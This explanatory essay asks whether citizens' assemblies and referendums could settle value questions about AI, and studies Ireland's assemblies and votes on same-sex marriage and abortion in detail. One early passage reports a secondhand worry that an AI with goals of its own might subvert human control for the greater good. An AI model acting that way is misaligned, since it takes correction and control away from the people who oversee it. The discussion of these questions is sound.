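# Citizens' Assemblies and Referendums on Deep Moral Questions, and Whether They Could Settle Value Questions Raised by AI

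## What are citizens' assemblies and referendums, and why might AI questions be left to them?

Citizens' assemblies and referendums are two ways for a country to put a question to its people instead of leaving it to politicians alone. A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, usually 50 to 200, chosen by lot to learn about the question, discuss it and make recommendations. A referendum is a vote of the whole electorate on a specific question. Several countries have used one or the other, or both in turn, on divisive moral questions such as abortion, same-sex marriage and assisted dying. Some researchers now argue that people should also settle certain questions about artificial intelligence democratically.

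Proponents would leave value questions about AI to the public because better engineering would not settle them. Suppose a company builds an AI system that reliably does what people want. Somebody still has to decide what to want, and people disagree about right and wrong. If a minister asks the system to draft a law giving AI systems legal rights, it will do so as well as it would draft a law denying them any rights.

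### What people want, or what is good

Researchers use the word *alignment* for the work of making AI systems behave as they should, but they mean different things by "should". Intent alignment means building AI that tries to do what the people it works for want it to do. The definition covers only motive, so a system that books the wrong train because it misread the timetable still counts as intent-aligned, and so does one that faithfully carries out a cruel instruction. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whose writing did much to establish this narrow usage, wrote in an earlier post, *Corrigibility*, that he wanted AI systems to let him find and correct his own mistakes in building them, keep him informed about their behaviour, leave him in control of his resources, and help him "make better decisions and clarify my preferences". In that last role, the AI helps a person work out what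 he wants but doesn't decide it for him.

Value alignment is the aim of building AI that itself holds and acts on good values. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic hopes that Claude will be "a genuinely good, wise, and virtuous agent". Yet by default Anthropic wants Claude to keep its personal opinions on contested political topics, such as abortion, to itself. This is partly because Claude talks with so many people that nudging them toward its own views could move a whole society in a way that no single person's opinions would. Anthropic also ranks human oversight above Claude's own ethics for now, reasoning that current models can act harmfully out of mistaken beliefs.

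Some people think an obedient AI would be safer than a virtuous one. In a comment thread on *Claude's new constitution*, one participant reported that a number of acquaintances prefer models that just obey orders, because a model with long-term goals of its own may conclude that it has to subvert human control for the greater good. This report is secondhand, but the worry makes sense regardless, and it is a reason to expect many developers to keep building AI that follows instructions.

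Even the idea of following instructions is ambiguous. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) calls "human values" and "human intentions" underspecified, and borrows the philosopher Iason Gabriel's list of five different things an AI could align with: instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. These can differ even for one person. Suppose a smoker instructs her AI assistant to order cigarettes every Monday. She intends never to run out, and she prefers smoking to quitting. But quitting would be in her interest because it would be better for her health, and giving tobacco companies money goes against her values. An assistant that served any one of these perfectly would fail her on another. A whole nation has the same problem, and its people also disagree with one another.

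The usual training methods also don't settle whose values go into an AI system. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model toward the ones they prefer. In constitutional AI, developers write down principles and train the model to follow them. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) points out that both methods put norms into a system once somebody has chosen them. The training would run the same way whether a panel of experts chose the norms (philosophers call rule by the knowledgeable *epistocracy*) or the public chose them by voting, by lot or by deliberation. The paper also collects moral objections that various authors have raised to leaving the choice to experts, for example that the result will favour particular groups, and that choosing values for everyone is not a fitting role for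 scientists alone.

### Leaving the question to people, with AI to help

One approach is for intent-aligned AI to leave some moral questions for humans to decide. These are called deferred value questions. The AI can still set out the competing positions, find the strongest objections to each, trace what each would commit people to, and check the facts they rely on. People then deliberate and decide.

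*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) draws a similar line. AI should make information easier to get, but it should not take over the work of weighing other people's perspectives and changing one's mind, because that work gives deliberation its democratic value. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) come to a similar view in *Positive Alignment*. They want AI that actively helps people flourish, but they recognize that such a system could easily become paternalistic, steering users by hidden assumptions about the good life. Their safeguard is that users and communities keep the power to decide which goals the system pursues.

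The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) takes the opposite view in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, arguing that people should eventually hand most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that reason about ethics and revise their values as they go. The blogger argues that such systems could be more virtuous than people, better at hard judgements and much faster, whereas people have put little effort into finding out what would be best and often do things they believe to be wrong. The blogger adds that, on some plausible views, a political system is desirable because it makes good decisions, not because the public has a say.

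*Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) considers an AI that understands human values perfectly and could therefore pick the research questions that scientists should pursue. The paper responds that values "are not fixed facts waiting to be discovered". A community partly decides what it cares about by deliberating, and an AI that supplied the answer, even the right one, would bypass that process. The paper acknowledges that human judgement can be biased, slow, or captured by narrow interests. It also argues that people should do more than approve an AI's proposals at the end. They should set the standards for judging the proposals, be able to give reasons for what they adopt, and keep a real power to refuse.

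It is unclear how far this argument applies beyond science funding. A badly chosen research agenda can be corrected later, but Bentham's Bulldog is concerned with decisions that could shape the whole long-term future. The higher the stakes, the harder it is to prefer a worse decision because people made it themselves. For now, though, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Bentham's Bulldog would hand decisions over only to systems that have shown alignment, philosophical ability, coherence and a good record on smaller decisions, and says that today's models lack stable preferences. Even then, Bentham's Bulldog thinks there should first be a period in which people make the big decisions in consultation with AI.

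An intent-aligned AI follows its operator, usually a company or a ministry. A nation could deliberate carefully about what AI should be allowed to do, but its conclusions would not change the AI's behavior unless the operator chose to comply or the law forced it to. Deferring to "people" therefore requires an institution that can turn their conclusions into rules.

### What makes a question moral

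A moral question is one on which people would still disagree about what is right or who counts even if they agreed on the facts. The facts alone can settle a technical question, such as how much electricity a data centre uses. Most public controversies involve both kinds of question, so it helps to imagine the facts settled and see what disagreement is left.

Better forecasting cannot settle how much risk to accept for faster progress. Suppose, with invented numbers, that everyone agrees that developing AI at full speed will bring medical advances that save a million lives that would be lost at a slower pace, and will add a one-in-a-thousand chance of a catastrophe that kills a billion people. The expected deaths from the catastrophe are 0.001 × 1,000,000,000, or one million, so the two options tie on a simple count of lives. Even so, few people would be indifferent between them. Some would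 say that nobody may impose such a risk on people who never agreed to it. Others would say that the deaths of patients waiting for treatment matter just as much, and others would ask whether to count the generations who would never be born.

Whether AI systems deserve legal protection also depends on both whether any of them can suffer and what a being's capacity to suffer would morally oblige others to do. The first is a factual question, though it may be very hard to answer. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that minds running on computers could become so numerous that, once they had political rights, they would end up making nearly all decisions. A vote on their protection might therefore also affect who can vote in later decisions.

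A third example is how far to alter human beings, whether by editing embryos, implanting devices in the brain or slowing ageing. Doctors can measure side effects, but even if every procedure were safe, people would disagree about whether parents may choose a child's traits and whether it matters that only some could afford to.

Not every moral question about AI needs a common answer, though. Laukkonen and colleagues favour many legitimate centres of oversight over a single one, so that different communities can shape their systems differently. That works for questions such as how bluntly an AI adviser should talk to its user, but not for legal protection, since a court cannot treat the same AI system as a rights-holder or as property depending on who is asking. The questions that merit a national procedure are those on which everybody has to live under the same rule.

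### Lots and quotas

A citizens' assembly is a type of mini-public, a group that organisers choose by lot to consider a public question. Citizens' juries are also mini-publics, but are smaller than assemblies. Selection by lot is called sortition, and organisers usually set quotas so that the group matches the population on traits such as age, sex and region.

The lottery commonly has two stages. Say organisers post 10,000 invitations to random addresses, and 400 people volunteer for 100 seats. Volunteers tend not to be typical of the population. If 40% of adults have a degree but 60% of the volunteers do, a plain draw from the 400 would seat about 60 graduates. A quota fixes the number of graduates at 40, to match the population. The organisers draw those 40 from the 240 graduate volunteers, who each have a one-in-six chance, and the other 60 members from the 160 non-graduates, who each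 have a three-in-eight chance.

Quotas also guard against an unlucky draw. In a simple random draw of 100 people, a minority that makes up a tenth of the population would get fewer than five seats about one time in forty. Quotas cannot remove the difference between the people who answer such a letter and the 9,600 who did not. On a moral question, the most important trait the quotas leave out may be prior opinion, and organisers can set a quota for that too if they have a reliable way of asking about it.

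A citizens' assembly is meant to find out what ordinary people conclude after spending weekends on a subject. Its vote should not be read as an opinion poll, because the public has not spent that time. With 100 members, chance alone also gives a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points either way, so a 55 to 45 split is weak evidence of which side has a majority outside the room.

### Kinds of referendum

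A referendum is binding if its result has legal force and advisory if it does not. An advisory vote can still be very hard for politicians to ignore, as with the 2016 British referendum on leaving the European Union.

Referendums also come about in different ways. Some constitutions require one for certain changes, as Ireland's does for any amendment to its text. Elsewhere a government or parliament may call one when it likes, which lets politicians pick the timing and the wording. In some countries citizens can start one by petition. In Switzerland, 100,000 signatures force a national vote on a proposed constitutional amendment. A government that does not want a public vote on AI can therefore avoid one unless the constitution or a petition requires it.

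### From mandate to law

When a country uses both instruments, the process typically starts when a government or parliament decides to convene an assembly, words its question and sets a deadline. The wording matters a great deal, because an assembly asked *how* to regulate a technology has no opening to say that nobody should build it. Members are then chosen by lot. In the learning phase, they hear from and question experts and, usually, campaigners. In the discussion phase, they meet mostly in small groups with a facilitator, and draft or amend recommendations. The members then vote, normally in secret, to show how much support each recommendation has, and a report goes to the government or parliament that convened the assembly.

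A citizens' assembly almost always has only the power to recommend. The government or parliament responds, and may accept the recommendations, change them, or shelve them. If it accepts them, a campaign and referendum follow when the constitution requires a popular vote or politicians want one. Parliament may then still have to write the law, because a yes to a general principle leaves the details open. Uptake means what governments, parliaments and voters do with an assembly's recommendations, and the process can fail at any of these points however well the members did their work.

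Ireland went through the whole sequence on abortion in two years, from May 2016, when the government committed to convening an assembly, to the referendum in May 2018. The Council of Europe, an organisation of European states that promotes human rights and democracy, describes the pace as deliberately slow, so that the public and the parties had time to debate. One of Bentham's Bulldog's main arguments for handing decisions over to AI is that rapid technological change will force decisions faster than people can make them. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* argues that nobody can compress the thinking without losing what makes deliberation worth having. If both are right, the sequence suits questions that a country can see coming some years ahead, but it would be a poor way to handle an emergency.

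### Legitimate, accepted, correct

People who praise such a process may be praising its legitimacy, its perceived legitimacy or the correctness of its result. A decision is legitimate if people who disagree with it still have good reason to accept it. Perceived legitimacy is how far people accept the decision as fairly made, as measured by surveys. Correctness is whether the decision was the right one.

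Any of these can occur without the others. If an assembly's organisers invited experts from only one side and nobody noticed, the public might widely accept a result that did not deserve it. Losers who have heard a rumour of fraud may reject an honest count. A fair vote after a fair debate can still endorse something cruel. On the argument of *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, a perfectly informed AI that announced the right answer without any deliberation would be correct but lack authority.

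Researchers can study perceived legitimacy by asking people whether they accept a decision. Judging whether the decision deserves that acceptance requires an argument about the procedure, including who set the question, who chose the experts and who had a vote. Correctness is the hardest to check on a moral question, because people who disagree about the answer would have to agree on a test. Citizens who will never agree about whether abortion is wrong may still agree that the lottery for choosing assembly members was fair and that the votes were counted honestly.

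## How did Ireland decide on same-sex marriage and abortion?

Ireland has twice put a divisive moral question to a body of randomly selected citizens, then to politicians, and then to the electorate. Voters approved same-sex marriage in May 2015 and removed a constitutional ban on abortion in May 2018. Both questions went to a referendum because the constitution prevented change. It explicitly protected the unborn, and judges had long read its protection of marriage as covering only a man and a woman.

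### The Constitutional Convention and marriage

The Constitutional Convention, which sat from late 2012 to 2014, grew out of Ireland's financial crisis. In 2011 angry voters threw out the government, and the two parties that replaced it, the centre-right Fine Gael and the smaller, centre-left Labour, had both promised political reform. *The Irish vote for marriage equality started at a constitutional convention*, written for Good Authority by three political scientists who advised the Convention, describes how academics ran a pilot citizens' assembly in June 2011 and took the findings to party leaders and senior officials. The pilot became the template for the Convention. Labour also wanted a referendum on same-sex marriage, but the prime minister, Enda Kenny of Fine Gael, was socially conservative and resisted.

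The Convention had 100 members: 66 citizens, 33 politicians and a chairman, Tom Arnold, who had run a charity. A polling company picked the citizens at random, balancing them by sex, age, region and social class. The parties chose their own politicians. Fine Gael's whip chose from volunteers, while Labour's parliamentarians voted on theirs.

Ireland took a risk by seating politicians beside citizens. In British Columbia and Ontario, citizens' assemblies without politicians had recommended new voting systems, but the parties stayed silent during the referendums on them, and both failed. Critics in Ireland worried instead that politicians would dominate the discussions. In *The effects of mixed membership in a deliberative forum*, Farrell, Suiter and colleagues (2019) used interviews, surveys of members and data from the table discussions, and found no evidence that this happened. The politicians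 leaned slightly liberal, but this seems to have had little effect on the outcomes, except perhaps on electoral reform. The members had also agreed at their first meeting to vote by secret ballot, so parties could not force their politicians to vote a certain way.

The government gave the Convention eight topics for eight meetings, including same-sex marriage, blasphemy, the electoral system, the voting age and the length of the president's term. The Convention discussed marriage over one weekend, 13 and 14 April 2013. According to the Convention on the Constitution (2013), members spent Saturday morning with constitutional lawyers and a specialist in family therapy. After lunch, three groups in favour of same-sex marriage had half an hour to make their case, and then the Catholic bishops, the Evangelical Alliance and the Knights of St Columbanus, a Catholic lay order, had half an hour to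 argue against it. A panel with speakers from both sides followed. Between sessions, members talked at small tables and reported back to the room. They went through the draft ballot paper on Sunday morning and had voted by lunchtime.

Members voted 79 to 19, with one offering no opinion, to change the constitution so that same-sex couples could marry (about 80%, though usually reported as 79%). They also voted 78 to 17 for wording that would require parliament to pass a marriage law, not just permit it to, and 81 to 12 for new laws on the parentage and guardianship of children in these families. They left freedom of religion, including what it would mean for faith schools, off the ballot.

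Even if all 33 politicians voted for same-sex marriage, the other 46 votes in favour must have come from citizens. That means at least 46 of the 66 citizens, or about 70%, supported it.

The government had promised to answer each report within four months. It received this one on 2 July 2013, and on 5 November ministers agreed to hold a referendum by mid-2015. Farrell and the other two advisers think the Convention's vote forced Kenny to act, but they have a stake in the Convention's reputation. By the time of the referendum, the government had accepted only five of the Convention's 40 recommendations.

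Alan Shatter, the justice minister, explained the plan that December in a debate in the Oireachtas, the Irish parliament (Oireachtas, *Third Report of the Constitutional Convention*, 2013). He expected opponents to argue that the referendum was about children, so he proposed a separate law on the legal position of children in non-traditional families. He said the country needed this law whether or not same-sex couples could marry. Parliament passed it a few weeks before the vote. The largest opposition parties, Fianna Fáil and Sinn Féin, also supported same-sex marriage.

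On 22 May 2015, 62% of voters approved same-sex marriage, on a turnout of about 60%. The same day they rejected, by nearly three to one, a proposal to lower the minimum age for presidential candidates, which the Convention had also recommended. Same-sex couples could marry from that November.

### Thirty years of votes on abortion

Abortion was already a crime in Ireland when campaigners began pressing for a constitutional ban, fearing that a future parliament or court might legalise it. In September 1983, 66.9% of voters approved the Eighth Amendment on a turnout of 53.7%, so about 36% of the electorate voted for it. The new clause, Article 40.3.3, committed the state to defend the right to life of the unborn "with due regard to the equal right to life of the mother".

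The Supreme Court had to work out what this meant in 1992, when it heard the case of a suicidal 14-year-old girl, pregnant as a result of rape, whom the state had tried to stop from travelling to England for an abortion. The judges ruled that abortion was lawful where there was a real and substantial risk to the woman's life, including a risk of suicide. That November the government held three referendums. Voters rejected a proposal to exclude suicide as a ground, but approved rights to travel abroad for an abortion and to receive information about abortion services abroad. In 2002 another government tried to exclude the suicide ground, and voters again rejected the proposal, by 50.4% to 49.6%.

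In both 1992 and 2002, some people voted no because they thought the wording too strict, and others because they thought it too lax. Politicians could not tell from the totals how many voters held each view. None of these votes let people say whether they still wanted the 1983 clause.

Savita Halappanavar died of sepsis in 2012 after a hospital refused her a termination during a miscarriage. In 2013 parliament passed a law setting out when doctors could end a pregnancy to save a woman's life. Campaigners still wanted the clause itself repealed, and by 2016 United Nations human rights bodies were also pressing the government to act. Fine Gael had promised a citizens' assembly in its election manifesto. It also needed the support of Katherine Zappone, an independent member of parliament who had made action on abortion a condition of joining the government. She and her wife had earlier gone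 to court over the state's refusal to recognise their marriage, and their case was still running when the Convention met.

Some people suspected that the minority government, whose leader was leaving, wanted to delay the abortion referendum until after it had left office, according to *Considering the First Phase of Ireland's Citizen Assembly* (Carolan, 2017). Carolan is a constitutional lawyer who took part in one session of the assembly.

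### Recruiting 99 citizens

The Citizens' Assembly of 2016 to 2018 had 99 citizens and a chair, the Supreme Court judge Mary Laffoy, but no politicians. Farrell, Suiter and Harris (2018), in *'Systematizing' constitutional deliberation*, think this was probably because many politicians preferred to stay away from abortion. The government also put climate change, ageing, referendum rules and fixed-term parliaments on the agenda, but abortion came first and got nine and a half days of meetings, compared with four for climate change.

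The market research company RED C recruited the members by knocking on doors. It set quotas for sex, age, social class and region, and lined up 99 substitutes at the same time. The government did not pay members for their time, which probably helps explain why so many left. Only 76 attended the first meeting, and RED C had to recruit a total of 152 people over 15 months to keep the seats filled. Assemblies in Canada and the Netherlands lost far fewer members.

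Early in 2018 the Assembly's staff discovered a worse fault. Seven members who had joined between December 2017 and January 2018 had not been properly selected at random. Some votes at the next meeting, on how to run referendums, had been close, so the staff treated those results as uncertain. The ballots on abortion had taken place eight months before the first of the seven joined, so the fault could not have affected them.

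RED C's quotas did not cover members' existing views on abortion. Carolan adds that people who agree to give up their weekends are likely to have more time, interest and self-confidence than most. In an Irish Times poll in March 2017, 16% of the public wanted to keep the clause as it was, and in April 13% of the Assembly did. With about 90 people voting, chance could easily produce that gap. But members had by then spent five weekends on the subject, so the similar figures cannot show that their views were typical when they arrived.

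### Five weekends

Laffoy described the programme to a parliamentary committee in September 2017 (Oireachtas, 2017). Members began in November 2016 with the history of the clause, the current law and how doctors applied it. Over the next two weekends they heard from experts on subjects they had requested, including rape, fatal foetal abnormalities and the experience of Irish women who went to Britain for abortions. The fourth weekend covered the legal options, personal testimony and campaign groups. Laffoy had hoped to finish there, but in January she added a fifth weekend only for drafting and voting, because she did not want to rush the vote into half a day.

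On every topic except ethics, Laffoy chose speakers for their expertise and ability to give impartial, factual information. On ethics, the members first heard an overview of ethical reasoning, and then speakers for and against abortion argued about the moral status of the foetus and a woman's right to decide.

Six women described how the clause had affected them during crisis pregnancies with different outcomes. Laffoy's team found most of them among women who had written to the Assembly, and asked a representative group to help find a woman whose situation the others didn't cover. The Assembly received more than 13,000 written submissions, too many for anyone to read. Staff published them all, drew a random sample for members to discuss, and pointed members to the personal stories.

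Seventeen campaign and representative groups each gave a paper and a presentation and then took questions. Laffoy said she chose them from a larger number of applicants based on how directly they addressed the clause, whether they had anything new to add, and the need for balance between the sides.

Between presentations, members sat at tables of seven or eight with a trained facilitator and a note-taker, and organisers changed the seating each weekend. In surveys by Farrell and colleagues, most members felt free to speak and thought others respected what they said. They were a little less positive about whether some people dominated. The researchers had an official role with the Assembly, whose staff helped pay for the work, but members' answers were confidential enough for them to make that criticism. Interviewees also agreed that the abortion weekends were tenser than the rest.

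### The ballots of April 2017

Members voted on 22 and 23 April 2017. Laffoy, her staff and a group of legal advisers had drafted the ballot paper after members sent in ideas. They split the decision into a series of ballots, with each result determining what came next. Members voted in booths, and a retired election official oversaw the count. On later ballots, members could choose "prefer not to state an opinion", and those votes were left out when calculating the majority. This let members who wanted to keep the clause continue voting without endorsing a way of changing it.

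The members voted 79 to 12 (87%) against keeping Article 40.3.3 in full. If they had voted to keep it, there would have been no further ballots.

This ballot asked members whether to delete the clause or to replace or amend it. Before they voted, Laffoy reminded them of a barrister's advice on how the courts might respond to deletion. The barrister, Brian Murray, thought the courts would most likely say that parliament was free to make any abortion law it liked. But they might instead revive an unwritten right to life that some judges had recognised before 1983, or find that a woman's rights to privacy and autonomy came first. The legal effect of deletion was therefore uncertain. Members chose to replace or amend the clause by 50 votes to 39, with two offering no opinion.

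A clause replacing the existing one on abortion could either leave the whole subject to parliament or set out rules in the constitution itself, which would limit what parliament could do. The Citizens' Assembly (2017) transcript shows members editing the question before they answered it. Members at one table objected that the draft mentioned rights of the unborn but not of the woman, and the organisers added the woman's rights. A member at another table wanted to drop the reference to the unborn from the option giving parliament the power to decide. The legal advisers replied that a court might then find such rights elsewhere in the constitution and use them to restrict parliament, so the reference stayed. Members voted 51 to 38 to leave the subject to parliament.

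**What the law should allow.** On Sunday members voted on possible grounds for abortion and on how late in pregnancy each should apply. Members' revisions had expanded the draft list from eight grounds to 13. In the official results (Citizens' Assembly, 2017), 99% supported allowing abortion where there was a real and substantial physical risk to the woman's life, 89% after rape, 89% where the foetus was likely to die before or shortly after birth, 80% for a serious abnormality that was not fatal, and 72% for socio-economic reasons. Abortion without restriction as to reasons had 64% support.

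The 12-week limit that later became so important was less popular than that last figure suggests. The Journal's *Citizens' Assembly recommends abortion to be allowed without restrictions* reports that 29 members, or 36%, opposed abortion without restriction, which implies that about 52 supported it. Of those supporters, 48% (about 25 people) wanted a limit of 12 weeks, 44% (about 23) wanted 22 weeks, and 8% (about 4) wanted no limit. So fewer than a third of the members who expressed a view chose 12 weeks, but it was the latest limit a majority would accept. About 52 would accept abortion on request up to 12 weeks, and only about 27 would accept it up to 22. For abortion on socio-economic grounds, the Assembly recommended a limit of 22 weeks.

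### Why people were confused

Campaigners had sought repeal of the Eighth Amendment for years, and on Saturday evening the news was that the Assembly had voted against repeal. On Sunday it backed abortion on request. Many observers had taken the option to "replace or amend" the Eighth Amendment to mean a compromise that would keep some constitutional protection for the unborn, but it also covered a clause making clear that parliament could legalise abortion. Members had to choose the legal method on Saturday before they could say on Sunday what law they wanted.

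Members were confused too. *Assembly votes to mandate Oireachtas to legislate for abortion*, in The Irish Times, reports that some said they had turned away from repeal because of the advice about legal uncertainty, and that one was no longer sure the advice was right. Laffoy refused to run the ballot again. Exchanges grew heated, some members alleged lobbying, and she ended the day by asking them to be collegial again. The Abortion Rights Campaign, which supported repeal, complains in *What actually happened at the Citizens' Assembly?* that the Assembly relied too heavily on one lawyer's opinion.

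Carolan thinks the members' choice made good sense. Nobody knew exactly what constitutional status the unborn had before 1983, or whether deleting the clause would restore it, so a plain repeal could have led to years of litigation over whether parliament could legislate at all. Replacing the clause with an explicit power to legislate would prevent that.

The Assembly's final position may have been the first choice of very few members. If all 39 who had voted to delete the clause then voted to hand the subject to parliament as the next best option, they would have needed only 12 others to reach 51. In that case, most of the 50 who had voted to replace or amend the clause wanted abortion rules to stay in the constitution. The ballots were secret, so nobody can say whether this happened. Any group that turns three options into two successive votes risks adopting an option that few of its members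 prefer.

### Complaints of bias

The Pro Life Campaign, which wanted to keep the Eighth Amendment, immediately rejected the result. Its spokeswoman Cora Sherlock said that the organisers had invited BPAS, Britain's largest abortion provider, but no group representing parents who believe they owe their child's life to the amendment (The Irish Post, *Irish Citizens' Assembly votes overwhelmingly in favour of abortion in Ireland*). When Laffoy's report came out in June, Newstalk quoted the campaign calling the Assembly a "farce" and demanding that the parliamentary committee investigate the Assembly before doing anything else.

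Laffoy told the committee that the speakers were impartial, that campaigners from both sides had appeared, and that the public could read every paper and watch footage of the voting weekend. She also said that the recommendations were only advisory, and that the Assembly could not and should not take over the role of elected politicians.

Laffoy also designed the programme on a principle. She told members in April that the Assembly had not taken the usual approach of giving each side equal time. It had started from the facts, and kept that kind of balance for the day when the campaigners spoke. This protects members from having to judge whether every speaker has an agenda, but it makes the choice of facts much more important. A session on women who travelled to Britain is factual, but so would be a session on women who continued a pregnancy because the law stood in their way and were later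 glad of it. Members' own requests shaped much of the programme, which partly answers Sherlock's complaint. Her specific point about which parents were missing deserved a specific reply, which Laffoy's opening statement to the committee did not give.

### From the committee to the law

Parliament had started setting up its committee in early April 2017, before the Assembly voted. The committee held its first public session on 20 September and reported on 20 December, just within its three-month deadline. Its main conclusion, according to the Oireachtas' *Committee on the Eighth Amendment of the Constitution publishes report* (2017), was that Article 40.3.3 should be deleted. It recommended putting nothing in its place, the option the Assembly had rejected by 50 votes to 39.

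The committee backed abortion without restriction up to 12 weeks, partly because it did not want women who had been raped to have to prove it. It did not accept the Assembly's recommendations to allow abortion for socio-economic reasons or for serious foetal abnormalities that were not fatal.

The government then agreed with the Assembly on the constitutional question. Early in 2018, on legal advice, ministers decided to replace the clause rather than simply delete it. They proposed a single sentence allowing the law to regulate the termination of pregnancy. In March they published an outline of the law they would introduce if voters agreed, including the 12-week limit. Voters were formally deciding only on the constitution, and the outline did not bind parliament. But it showed people what was likely to follow, and opponents built much of their campaign around the 12 weeks.

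The main parties let their members campaign on either side, and the Council of Europe notes that both campaigns grew largely outside the parties. On 25 May 2018, 66.4% of voters chose to remove the Eighth Amendment, on a turnout of 64%. About 43% of the electorate therefore voted to remove it, compared with the 36% who had voted to put it in. Whether the Assembly changed how people voted is a separate question, as is why voters rejected two proposals on family and care in 2024.

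Parliament passed the Health (Regulation of Termination of Pregnancy) Act that December, and services began on 1 January 2019. The Act allows abortion on request up to 12 weeks, after a three-day wait. Later in pregnancy, it allows abortion if there is a risk to the woman's life or a risk of serious harm to her health, or if the foetus has a condition likely to cause death before birth or within 28 days after it. The Act is narrower than the Assembly's recommendations and close to the committee's.

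### How long each stage took

The months below are to the nearest half.

| Question | Stage | Dates | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marriage | Convention's vote to delivery of its report | April to July 2013 | 2½ |
| Marriage | Report to government decision | July to November 2013 | 4 |
| Marriage | Decision to referendum | November 2013 to May 2015 | 18½ |
| Marriage | Referendum to first marriages under the new law | May to November 2015 | 6 |
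| Abortion | Government commitment to Assembly's first weekend on abortion | May to November 2016 | 6½ |
| Abortion | First weekend to final ballots | November 2016 to April 2017 | 5 |
| Abortion | Ballots to delivery of the report | April to June 2017 | 2 |
| Abortion | Report to committee's first public session | June to September 2017 | 2½ |
| Abortion | Committee's work | September to December 2017 | 3 |
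| Abortion | Committee's report to referendum | December 2017 to May 2018 | 5 |
| Abortion | Referendum to Act | May to December 2018 | 7 |

Counting from the Convention's vote, same-sex marriage took about as long to reach a referendum as abortion did. The government chose most of that delay. It waited a year and a half after agreeing to hold the referendum, partly so that it could pass the law on children first. On abortion, the citizens' work took five of the 31 months.

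## Did the assemblies change the outcome in Ireland?

Irish voters approved same-sex marriage and legal abortion after randomly selected citizens had recommended both, but they might have done so anyway. The assemblies could have made a difference by leading politicians to call votes they would otherwise have avoided, changing the questions put to voters, teaching voters about the issues, or persuading some to switch sides. The evidence is much stronger for some of these effects than for others.

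Much of the evidence also comes from people who were involved. Courant's *Citizens' Assemblies for Referendums and Constitutional Reforms* notes that a small group of researchers, who had helped to organise or promote several of the Irish assemblies, wrote most of the articles about them. Courant had no such role, and watched every session of the Citizens' Assembly of 2016 to 2018.

### Getting a vote called

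The Constitutional Convention probably helped push the prime minister, Enda Kenny, into backing a marriage referendum. *Understanding the 2015 Marriage Referendum in Ireland* (Elkink, Farrell and colleagues, 2015) points out that he could easily have put it off, because the coalition's programme for government did not promise one. It adds that every party had members in the Convention, which made it harder for any of them to exploit the issue afterwards.

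Doyle and Walsh (2020), constitutional lawyers who advised the later Citizens' Assembly, are less sure in *Deliberation in Constitutional Amendment* that the Convention changed the outcome. Fine Gael came to support same-sex marriage only after the Convention, but opinion was moving the same way in other countries, and England and Wales legalised it in 2013. The Convention may have changed minds, or it may only have coincided with a change already under way.

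Pressure for a referendum on abortion predated the Assembly, but politicians were still nervous. One told Courant that some voters on the doorstep made clear that a candidate's position on abortion would decide their vote. Handing the subject to citizens let politicians avoid blame from either side.

The Assembly's answer went further than politicians expected. Leo Varadkar, who became prime minister soon afterwards, said, "I honestly don't know if the public would go as far". Demonstrators then carried signs telling him to listen to the Citizens' Assembly, and within a year his government had called the referendum. We can't know whether this would have happened without the Assembly. But politicians had avoided abortion for decades, and an assembly like this could show them that the subject was less dangerous than they feared.

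### Shaping the question

Before the Assembly met, many people had suggested a compromise that would change the constitution to allow abortion in more circumstances, such as rape or fatal foetal abnormality. According to *Shaping Public Debate* (2018), a post on the IACL-AIDC constitutional law blog, the Assembly's proposal of abortion on request up to 12 weeks was far more radical.

Doyle and Walsh think the Assembly mattered most on abortion on request. Large majorities opposed it when the Assembly began work, and 18 months later a large majority implicitly accepted it. Doyle and Walsh credit the Assembly with helping to put that option on the agenda and to build agreement on the form of the amendment, but not with creating the demand for reform.

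Voters in 2018 approved the 12 weeks only implicitly, because they could not vote on it separately, though they knew it was likely to follow. Someone who wanted abortion to be legal only after rape had to choose between keeping the existing ban and letting parliament go much further. Many such people may have voted yes reluctantly.

It is harder to say whether the wording of the amendment came from the Assembly. The government agreed with the Assembly, and not the parliamentary committee, that the old clause should be replaced instead of just deleted. The Hansard Society's *Bridging representative and direct democracy* interprets this as following the Assembly. But ministers acted on the Attorney General's advice about the same legal uncertainty that had worried the Assembly's members. Having heard similar advice, the two groups could have reached the same answer separately.

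### Informing voters

Some voters knew very little about the Convention. Elkink and colleagues used a telephone survey of 1,006 adults, conducted in the days after the 2015 referendum, that asked whether each of four statements about the Convention was true. Of the respondents, 77% knew that it had recommended a referendum on marriage, and 56% knew that ordinary citizens had taken part. Only 34% correctly answered whether it had recommended abolishing the upper house of parliament. Overall, 54% got two or fewer answers right, and someone guessing every time would get two right on average.

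The survey also asked four questions about what the yes vote would do, such as whether clergy would now have to marry same-sex couples. People who knew more about the Convention did only slightly better on these, with one score accounting for less than 1% of the variation in the other. Elkink and colleagues take this as a good sign, since it suggests that awareness of the Convention isn't just a stand-in for being well informed. But it is also evidence against the idea that the Convention taught the public what the referendum meant, because in that case those who had followed it should have known noticeably more.

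The Citizens' Assembly got more coverage, and Courant cites an estimate that 66% of voters in the abortion referendum were aware of it. Its hearings also brought first-hand accounts of the abortion ban into public debate. Some of these accounts may have reached people who didn't know they came from the Assembly, which would be hard to measure in a survey.

### Moving votes

The best evidence on why people voted as they did in 2018 is an exit poll that the national broadcaster, RTÉ, ran with four universities. Interviewers questioned 3,779 people leaving 175 polling stations, at least one in every constituency. Of these, 69.4% had voted yes, three points above the actual result.

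*The death of conservative Ireland?* (Elkink, Farrell and colleagues, 2020) found that church attendance best separated yes voters from no voters, with age close behind and party preference far less important. Of those who went to church at least once a week, 38% voted yes, against 83% of those who went less often. Among people under 25, 87% voted yes, compared with 30% of those over 75. Church attendance and age were themselves closely related, since 81% of people aged 75 or over went to church regularly, compared with 11% of those under 30.

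The interviewers asked about a third of the sample to judge three statements about the Assembly as true or false. The researchers then used logistic regression to estimate how the odds of a yes vote changed with each correct answer, holding fixed age, education, religion, churchgoing, party and the person's own view of abortion. Each extra correct answer was associated with about 1.4 times the odds of a yes vote. For a voter otherwise equally likely to vote either way, that corresponds to a rise from 50% to about 59%. With only 771 people in this part of the analysis, the true odds ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1 to 1.8. The estimate falls to about 1.2 if unanswered questions are counted as wrong. Trust in the Assembly made no detectable difference.

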